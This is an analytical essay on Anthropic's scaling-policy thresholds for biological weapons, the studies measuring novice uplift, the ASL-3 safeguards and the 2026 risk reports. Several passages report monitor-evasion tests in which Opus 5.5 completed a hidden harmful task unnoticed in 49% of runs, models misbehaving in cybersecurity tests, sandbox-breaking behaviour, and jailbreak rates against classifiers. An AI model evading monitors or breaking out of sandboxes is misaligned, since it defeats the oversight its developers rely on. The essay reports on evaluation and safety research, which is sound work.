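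Of the studies with people, the one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to concluding that models had already passed a threshold like CBRN-3. They wrote that people without expert training could match or exceed experts on such tasks, and that more people could now get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

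The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that the multiplier looks less impressive beside the underlying rates, which were about 5% correct without models and 17% with them. Those rounded rates give a ratio of about 3.4, so the headline figure must combine the results in some other way. Novices with models could beat experts despite this low accuracy because the questions are very hard. Experts average only about 22% on the virology questions with images that Anthropic also uses.

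The study also provides little evidence about Opus 4 in particular, because Anthropic released the model halfway through data collection and only 11% of participants used it. The others relied on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CBRN-3 concerns the help a Claude model gives, so a result for a mixture of companies' models is only indirect evidence.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

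According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Anthropic ran an earlier practical experiment on basic biology procedures in 2024 and found no evidence that access to Claude improved people's performance.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a far more thorough trial. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences, so they were fairly close to the people CBRN-3 describes. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory, where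 they had goals to meet but no instructions. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, grow human cells, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody practised a dangerous process from start to finish. They chose in advance, as the main result, the share of people who completed the middle three tasks.

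Participants given access to models could use any of the leading systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers such as those in ASL-3. They could still refuse requests, as they had learned to in training, but the tasks were harmless, so refusals probably had little effect.

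Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. That difference just missed significance among everyone enrolled, but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions.

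### What nine successes can show

The main result depends on nine people. If two more participants with models had finished, the group with models would have been ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. At the rates they saw, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial like this could easily miss a moderate effect, though it would probably have caught a very large one.

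The team fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. The estimated gain on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI models helped. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These figures make better use of the data than a count of nine successes, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, and it depends on their assumptions about how the tasks relate.

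The upper limit of 2.62 is lower than Anthropic's 2.8×, but this does not show that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, because Anthropic's figure compares average marks on a written plan and the laboratory figure compares the chances of completing a task. Anthropic has not published a conversion between them, although it uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test results.

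Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst-case risk. They made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the materials and the laboratory, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to combine the steps. But participants had eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's comparison has up to a year.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to predict it. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them. The virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the outcome, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance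 of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was reasonable, because the trial was informative about beginners in a laboratory and much less so about attacks.

### Why good test scores did not carry over

Written plans and test questions mostly measure knowledge. A plan can earn marks for a step its author could not carry out. A test question describes the problem clearly, usually in an expert's words, but a beginner in a laboratory may not know that something has gone wrong, let alone how to describe it to a model. In the laboratory trial, participants with models lost confidence in them over the eight weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

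One explanation is that biology depends on "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, better models might not help novices much. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this barrier is weaker than people often claim. They separate routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years, and they think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners without a mentor, but very few completed all three core tasks.

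In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked for a different cause by rereading the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on how people chose materials and a method for the DNA task, a step that could be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting the materials right, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

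The success rate at the hands-on stage therefore rises from about 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice, which caused some of the errors that looked like clumsiness at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

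This is good evidence about why people failed, but weaker evidence about how many would have succeeded with better advice. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful than the others, and the others might still have failed at the bench. SecureBio's researchers also helped write the study of computer tasks and the essay on tacit knowledge, so these three sources are not fully independent.

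### Two readings of "significantly help"

Each kind of result offers some evidence that the Opus 4 generation had crossed the threshold and some that it had not.

| Evidence | For significant help | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans (Anthropic) | Opus 4 raised the average score about 2.5 times | Everyone still made critical errors |
| Computer problems (Zhang and colleagues) | Novices with models beat experts on three of four sets | About 83% of their answers were wrong |
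| Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps | It completed the core tasks no more often |

The readers disagree partly about what "significantly" means. If it means a large improvement over what someone could do unaided, the written trial comes close to showing it. If it means taking a person from failure to success, none of the studies shows this, because the written plans were all flawed and the laboratory trial found no gain in completed work.

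The number of people who might try also matters. If 1,000 novices attempted something as hard as the core tasks, about 66 would succeed at the internet group's rate, and about 87 would succeed if the gain matched the trial's best estimate. Those 21 extra successes are a small increase in any one person's chance, but Anthropic's stated worry about ASL-3 is that large numbers of people could use an unguarded model. The averages do not show what the best participants achieved with help, which matters to anyone worried about the few most capable attackers.

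How to treat this uncertainty depends on what Anthropic had to show. METR (2026) published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who thinks it showed the current risk to be lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. The author also warns that such trials may understate what models can do in practice, because they also measure how well people use them, and 40% of participants given models never uploaded an image for help. If Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, the laboratory result would count heavily against that conclusion. But version 2.2 of its policy required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so it is not enough to show this.

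### Trials with newer models

No comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Developers have instead been testing what the models can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which OpenAI's model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. The test doesn't measure whether a beginner could follow the model's advice at a real bench. Anthropic's later trials with PhD-level biologists concerned the higher threshold, CBRN-4.

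One obstacle is that these trials are slow. According to METR, the 2025 trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author suggests running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check whether the quick automated tests are informative.

Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a 2026 repeat to find only 7% of people with models completing the core tasks. They made that forecast before anyone had traced so many of the failures to bad advice. They also put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if 25% of people with models completed the tasks, compared with 5% of those without.

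A new trial with newer models would be informative about Opus 4 mainly if novices gained little, since a large gain might come only from abilities that Opus 4 lacks.

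## February 2026 onwards: a rewritten policy and the models released under it

On 24 February 2026, a week after releasing Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, dropped its plan to define ASL-4, and stopped requiring itself to choose a safety level for each release. By early October 2026 it had released ten models under the new policy, counting models that differ only in their safeguards as one. It gave each model safeguards against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. It usually explained that it was treating the models as able to give that help, which is a weaker claim than saying they could.

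### What version 3.0 kept and what it dropped

Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to have regardless of competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

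GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 commits it to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks, but its own safeguards fall short of theirs. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which it said had always been true.

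Anthropic now uses the ASL labels only for safeguards it already has, so it dropped ASL-4 before specifying it. It found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for more capable models, and prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover.

The policy made the ASL-3 protections a standing commitment. For models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, controls on who gets exemptions, continued searches for jailbreaks, and security for model weights. Anthropic may change the details, but it commits to "equally or more robust measures over time". This is firmer than version 2.2, which allowed an exception if competitors lacked equivalent protections.

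However, Anthropic also dropped the rule for models whose abilities are in doubt, which had put Opus 4 under ASL-3. Version 3.0 requires the safeguards only for models that have the relevant ability. Anthropic has continued to apply ASL-3 protections to models whose ability is in doubt, but the policy no longer requires it to.

### Why the thresholds proved ambiguous

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would be a clear public event, after which it would add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that this plan had mostly failed because the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell for certain whether they had crossed them.

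Anthropic gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Claude models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, probably the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues, and found the results ambiguous. More powerful models had also come out by the time such studies finished.

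Anthropic had responded to its own doubts by adding safeguards, but those doubts were a weak argument for asking others to do the same. The company gave two further reasons for the rewrite: the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report that called the top security standard on RAND's scale, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

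This account explains why thresholds failed as public evidence. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the rule about doubt, because that rule had worked well for ASL-3 and became hard to follow only at the next threshold. Anthropic lists ASL-3 among the policy's successes and says it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3.0 replaced the two CBRN thresholds with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production in the policy, and CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere. CB-1 is nearly the same as CBRN-3, except that it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and specifies weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

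Anthropic changed CB-2 in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The new wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 in version 3.0 | CB-2 since version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
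| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons and deploy them | The same | Replaces the scarce expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to harm and advise policymakers | The same |
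| Recommended for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near the second-highest level on RAND's scale | The same |

Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 requires less than the ASL-4 safeguards it had expected to need for CBRN-4. Stronger security against theft is now only a recommendation for the industry, while Anthropic itself would have to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request.

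The May revision raised the level of help a model must provide to cross the threshold, but lowered how harmful the weapon must be. For example, a model might let a team of recent PhDs finish a design in six months instead of two years, though the team still needs a leading specialist to catch its mistakes. If the weapon were far worse than COVID-19, this could well count as significant help under the February wording. It would not count under the May wording, because the model has not replaced the specialist. A model that does replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross the May threshold but not the February one.

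The stated purpose was to "better track the threat model of concern", and the new definition is clearer about what a tester should look for. It also leaves out a risk that Anthropic was still unsure about in June, when it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 might speed up people who already had the expertise to develop novel weapons, by an uncertain amount. That uncertainty would have put the model's status under the February threshold in doubt, but a model can speed up experts a great deal without crossing the May threshold.

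### Risk Reports in place of release verdicts

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could release a model only after deciding which safeguards it needed. Version 3.0 drops this requirement, and Anthropic instead promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly available models and any internal model that adds significant risk.

For each threat, the company must set out how the harm could happen, what its tests found, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains. It must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also report where its practice departed from what it described last time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

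A Risk Report can reveal problems that an assessment of a single model would miss, such as a safeguard that has stopped working across several models. But Anthropic no longer has to produce one for each new release. Under version 3.0, a release needed its own published discussion only if the model was significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, met that condition because the February report covered models only up to Opus 4.6.

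Version 3.3 narrowed the condition, and Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Opus 4.7 would probably not have needed a separate discussion under this rule, because it was weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had already published an analysis. Although the obligation is now lighter, Anthropic still publishes a system card with findings on CB-1 and CB-2 for each release.

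Outsiders may now see more than before. Version 3.0 requires an external review only if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic was already piloting such reviews, and METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, using some non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its judgement of the risk mainly on its staff survey.

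In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its own power to request an external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time.

### The releases from April to October

The table quotes the wording that Anthropic uses in its Transparency Hub, a public page that summarises the system card of each model.

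| Model and month (2026) | Wording on CB-1 | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Safeguards "for CB-1 risks" | At least as strong as the earlier ASL-3 protections; selected partners only |
| Opus 4.7, April | Could give relevant help "that could save even experts substantial time" | At least as strong as the earlier ASL-3 protections |
| Opus 4.8, May | Anthropic released it "under CB-1 capabilities" | The same protections that Opus 5 later had |
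| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic released both "under CB-1 capabilities" | Broader blocks for Fable 5; selected partners only for Mythos 5 |
| Sonnet 5, June | "We think it is capable of significantly helping" people with basic technical backgrounds | Real-time classifiers and related measures |
| Opus 5, July | "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" | ASL-3 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Same as Opus 5 | ASL-3, with broader blocks for Fable 5.1; restricted access for Mythos 5.1 |
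| Opus 5.5, September | "we treat it as having that capability" | ASL-3, with broader blocks |
| Sonnet 5.5, September | "we treat" it as able to give this help | Same as Opus 5 |
| Haiku 5.5, October | "We treat it as meeting our CB-1 threshold" | Same as Opus 5 |

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its scaling policy. The model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it only to partners working on cyber defence. This was the strictest limit Anthropic placed on any model that spring, but the company wrote that the decision did not come from its scaling policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks.

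Anthropic sold one underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners in cyber defence and biology and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work that speeds up frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier blocks a request, the latest Opus model answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers broad and hard to evade so that it could launch sooner, and expected to reduce the resulting false alarms later.

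The broader blocks affect legitimate science because they limit "dual-use" biology, research that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying the toxic parts of snake venom. The company argues that skilled attackers can exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

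### Does Anthropic say that its models have crossed CB-1?

Since July 2026, Anthropic has said that it cannot be sure whether its models pass the threshold, and it has applied safeguards as if they do. For Opus 5 in July and the 5.1 models in September, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether *any* model passes the threshold. It justified the safeguards by saying that the new model was broadly more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as able to give significant help. For Opus 5.5, it changed "more capable" to "as capable". For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it wrote only "treat", without "conservatively".

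Some earlier statements went further. In June, Anthropic wrote that it thought Sonnet 5 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make known weapons. This is close to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, although in the previous sentence Anthropic said it was conservatively treating Sonnet 5 like earlier models such as Sonnet 4.6. The same month, in its summary of Fable 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 had abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". The policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so Anthropic was probably using the word loosely. A few weeks later, it wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether any model passed the threshold.

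*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary by hugobowne, gives the finding for Mythos Preview as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed". Anthropic's own summary of the model mentions safeguards for CB-1 risks but does not say whether the model crossed the threshold.

Counting the earlier shift from "precautionary" to "demonstrated capabilities", the wording changed at least three times in about a year. In these summaries, Anthropic cites no new evidence about novices for any of the 2026 changes. It said Opus 4.7 could save experts time and connect information across fields, but CB-1 concerns non-experts. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic compared them with models that already had the safeguards, but it had never determined whether those models had crossed the threshold. The automated tests it cites for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 only show how they compare with other Claude models.

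In April, Anthropic described the catastrophic risk under CB-1, with safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible". From Sonnet 5 onwards, it described the risk as "low but not negligible".

### How Anthropic ruled out CB-2

Anthropic has been much more definite about novel weapons. It found that Opus 4.7, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, and it applied its finding for Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, which is generally weaker.

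Anthropic's reasons changed little between April and September. It found Opus 4.7 good at combining published research but poor at tasks that needed a new approach. The model tended to overcomplicate experiments and could not reliably separate workable plans from unworkable ones. In Mythos 5.1, experts found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration. They found no improvement on these weaknesses in Opus 5.5, which also sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts.

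Scores on a test of designing new proteins rose from 20.2% for Sonnet 5 to 40.4% for Mythos 5, 42.4% for Opus 5 and 46.0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said Opus 5 improved significantly over Opus 4.8 on the company's automated evaluations for novel weapons.

The finding therefore depends mostly on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, makes this point and notes that Anthropic had apparently last introduced a new automated test for CB-2, in which a model has to design RNA sequences, in May with Opus 4.8. Human judgement is probably the right evidence for a threshold about replacing a specialist, and a fixed test would struggle to measure strategic sense. But a judgement like "weak novel ideation" has no pass mark, at least in Anthropic's summaries, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close each model came to the threshold.

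Experts found that Opus 5.5 made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. This bears directly on the revised threshold, because a team that needs a specialist to catch the model's mistakes has not replaced the specialist. The evidence supports the finding fairly well for a team with no relevant training, but less well for the recent PhDs in Anthropic's definition, who might catch more of the errors.

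Anthropic nevertheless extended its safeguards for some models that it said had not crossed CB-2. The broader biology blocks on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are much like the company's plan for a model that does cross CB-2, which is to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had added safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them.

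In practice, this gives Anthropic a level of protection between CB-1 and CB-2 for which its policy defines no threshold, so applying it depends heavily on judgement. Opus 5, for example, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests for novel weapons, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic released it without the broader blocks it had put on Fable 5. Anthropic said "additional evidence" showed Mythos 5 to be stronger in this field, but the summary does not describe that evidence.

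### Research and misalignment

Version 3.0 also ended the argument over the AI R&D-4 threshold by replacing it with a much higher one, for models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

Anthropic has had trouble defining "dramatically accelerate" as well. It first described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. For example, if developers normally triple both the computation they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, they make a ninefold gain annually. Two years of progress would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and a model would have to help achieve that in one year.

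In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes, however large their contribution. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was not close to being able to do this. It scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace them would score about 85%.

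A separate threshold covers models that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit serious sabotage. Anthropic's earlier work on sabotage risk reports now falls under this threshold. Anthropic says this threat model applies to Opus 4.7 and to most of the models that followed. It can be more direct about this than about CB-1 because a company knows how much it uses its own models and what access it gives them, whereas CB-1 depends on what an unknown novice could do.

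In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without being caught by an automated monitor. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it almost always caught Opus 5.5. When it could not, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time.

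### The gap in the filters

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. In the 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased internal model, which it calls Model 2 and does not plan to sell.

The most important disclosure for ASL-3 concerned its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for security specialists, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that the disclosure led it to retroactively raise its risk rating for non-novel weapons, though the rating was still no higher than low.

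The dates imply that contractors' conversations lacked ASL-3's main defence against misuse through the launches of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Contractors are a smaller and more identifiable group than the public, so the gap probably mattered less than one would expect from the number of conversations. No test of a model's abilities could have found it, because the fault was in the safeguards rather than the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a type of report introduced by version 3.0, in which it must record how its safeguards departed from what it had described.

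## What a threshold determination means when the precaution is the default

An outsider could take a model's published safety level to mean that the model has a dangerous ability, that the developer is unsure whether it does, or that the developer has put certain safeguards in place. "Released under ASL-3" has always described the safeguards, but between May 2025 and the middle of 2026 it came to suggest something different about the model's abilities and the developer's doubt about them.

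When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed those protections. A reader could still reasonably infer that Opus 4 was nearer the capability threshold than Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 three months earlier, or Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2 the same day.

A year later, every new Opus and Sonnet model had at least the ASL-3 safeguards. A model's level is evidence about its ability only if the developer sometimes assigns a different level. In an invented example, an outsider believes that 30 of every 100 new models have the dangerous ability. If the developer gives the higher level to those 30 and to half of the other 70, then 65 models get it, and each has a 46% chance of having the ability. If the developer gives the higher level to all 100, the chance stays at 30%, and the outsider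 learns nothing from the level. By mid-2026, Anthropic's larger models were close to the second case.

| What the level might mean | Opus 4, May 2025 | Larger Claude models, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | Anthropic made no such claim, but the level set Opus 4 apart from Sonnet 4 | The level no longer set one large model apart from another |
| The developer is unsure | Anthropic wrote this beside the level | Readers had to look for it in the accompanying documents |
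| Safeguards are in place | Yes, for the first time | Yes, as a standing commitment |

Readers had to read Anthropic's system cards and public summaries to learn what it believed about a model's ability, and the wording varied. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which is firmer than the wording of the summaries, but added that it held its judgement on chemical and biological risks with some uncertainty. The most likely reading is that Anthropic thinks its recent models probably have the ability but doesn't consider this proven.

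The ASL-3 level was less reliable than it looked, even as a description of safeguards, because the blocking classifiers had been off for contractors for eleven months.

### Has any level come down?

Anthropic seems never to have lowered the level of a model or a product line. The Opus line moved up to ASL-3 with Opus 4, the Sonnet line with Sonnet 4.5, and the Haiku line with Haiku 5.5. Haiku 4.5 was under ASL-2, like the earlier Haiku models, so it was not a step down. Opus 4 kept its provisional safeguards until Anthropic withdrew the model.

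Anthropic has relaxed some restrictions without lowering a safety level. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, so it presented the change as more precise blocking, not as a finding that the model was less dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has also revised two of the thresholds.

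The record is a weak test of whether Anthropic would ever lower a model line's safety level. Each new model was generally stronger than the last in its line, so Anthropic would have lowered a line's level only if it had found strong new evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared. The eight-week laboratory trial was the best candidate for such evidence, but Anthropic called its results ambiguous.

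### Why there was little to gain from a finding

Clearing an older model became less useful once Anthropic had stronger ones. A finding in early 2026 that Opus 4 was well below CBRN-3 would have applied to Opus 4 and weaker models, but not to Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which Anthropic was selling by then. Such a finding was also harder to reach because the tests were saturated.

The safeguards were also already built, and much of their cost did not depend on how many models they covered. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected the security half of ASL-3 to take roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. Moving one model back to ASL-2 would have saved little while other models still needed the protection.

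The classifiers add computation to each request, because a second program has to check the conversation. Anthropic's research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations. Both figures come from a research version. Anthropic described the extra computation for the system that guarded Opus 4 at launch only as "moderate".

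A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paying outsiders to attack each one with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as serious when a single method got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

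| Design | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, which checks prompts and answers separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
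| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last design uses little compute because its first stage, a probe, needs almost no new computation. The probe is a simple formula that estimates whether an exchange is harmful from activations, the internal numbers a language model already produces while writing an answer. In a month-long "shadow" test, the system judged real traffic to Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, adapted from Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores.

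The clear improvement in this design is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using it to guard Opus 4 would add about 1% to the computation required. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, which is 87% lower than the original system's but only about a third lower than that of the last generation in its table. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because testers found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final design, and would have found about two at the two-classifier design's rate.

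A rough calculation shows how this changes the incentive to test whether a model needs the filters. Suppose a model costs $1 billion a year to run and a trial has a one in three chance of showing that the filters are unnecessary. If the filters add 23.7% to the running cost, the trial's expected saving is $79 million a year. If they add 1%, the expected saving is about $3.3 million a year, which is still more than the $1.9 million the 2025 laboratory trial cost. Cheap filters therefore reduce the financial reason to run a trial but do not remove it.

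Time is the bigger obstacle. That trial took more than a year of work, and Anthropic sold Opus 4 for just under 13 months. Even if Anthropic had started a similar trial on release day, it would have had the result at about the time it withdrew the model.

The broader blocks on the Fable models put much more of the burden on users. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security. Organisations can apply for fuller access through a verification programme. A finding that the model did not need the blocks would help biologists a lot, but so far Anthropic has reduced the burden mainly by improving the filters and vetting users.

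### The case for acting before proof

If a developer waits for proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, the model is available without them in the meantime, and models near a threshold take the longest to assess. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made this argument in July 2025, when the company added safeguards to a new product. He conceded that OpenAI could not be sure the product would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

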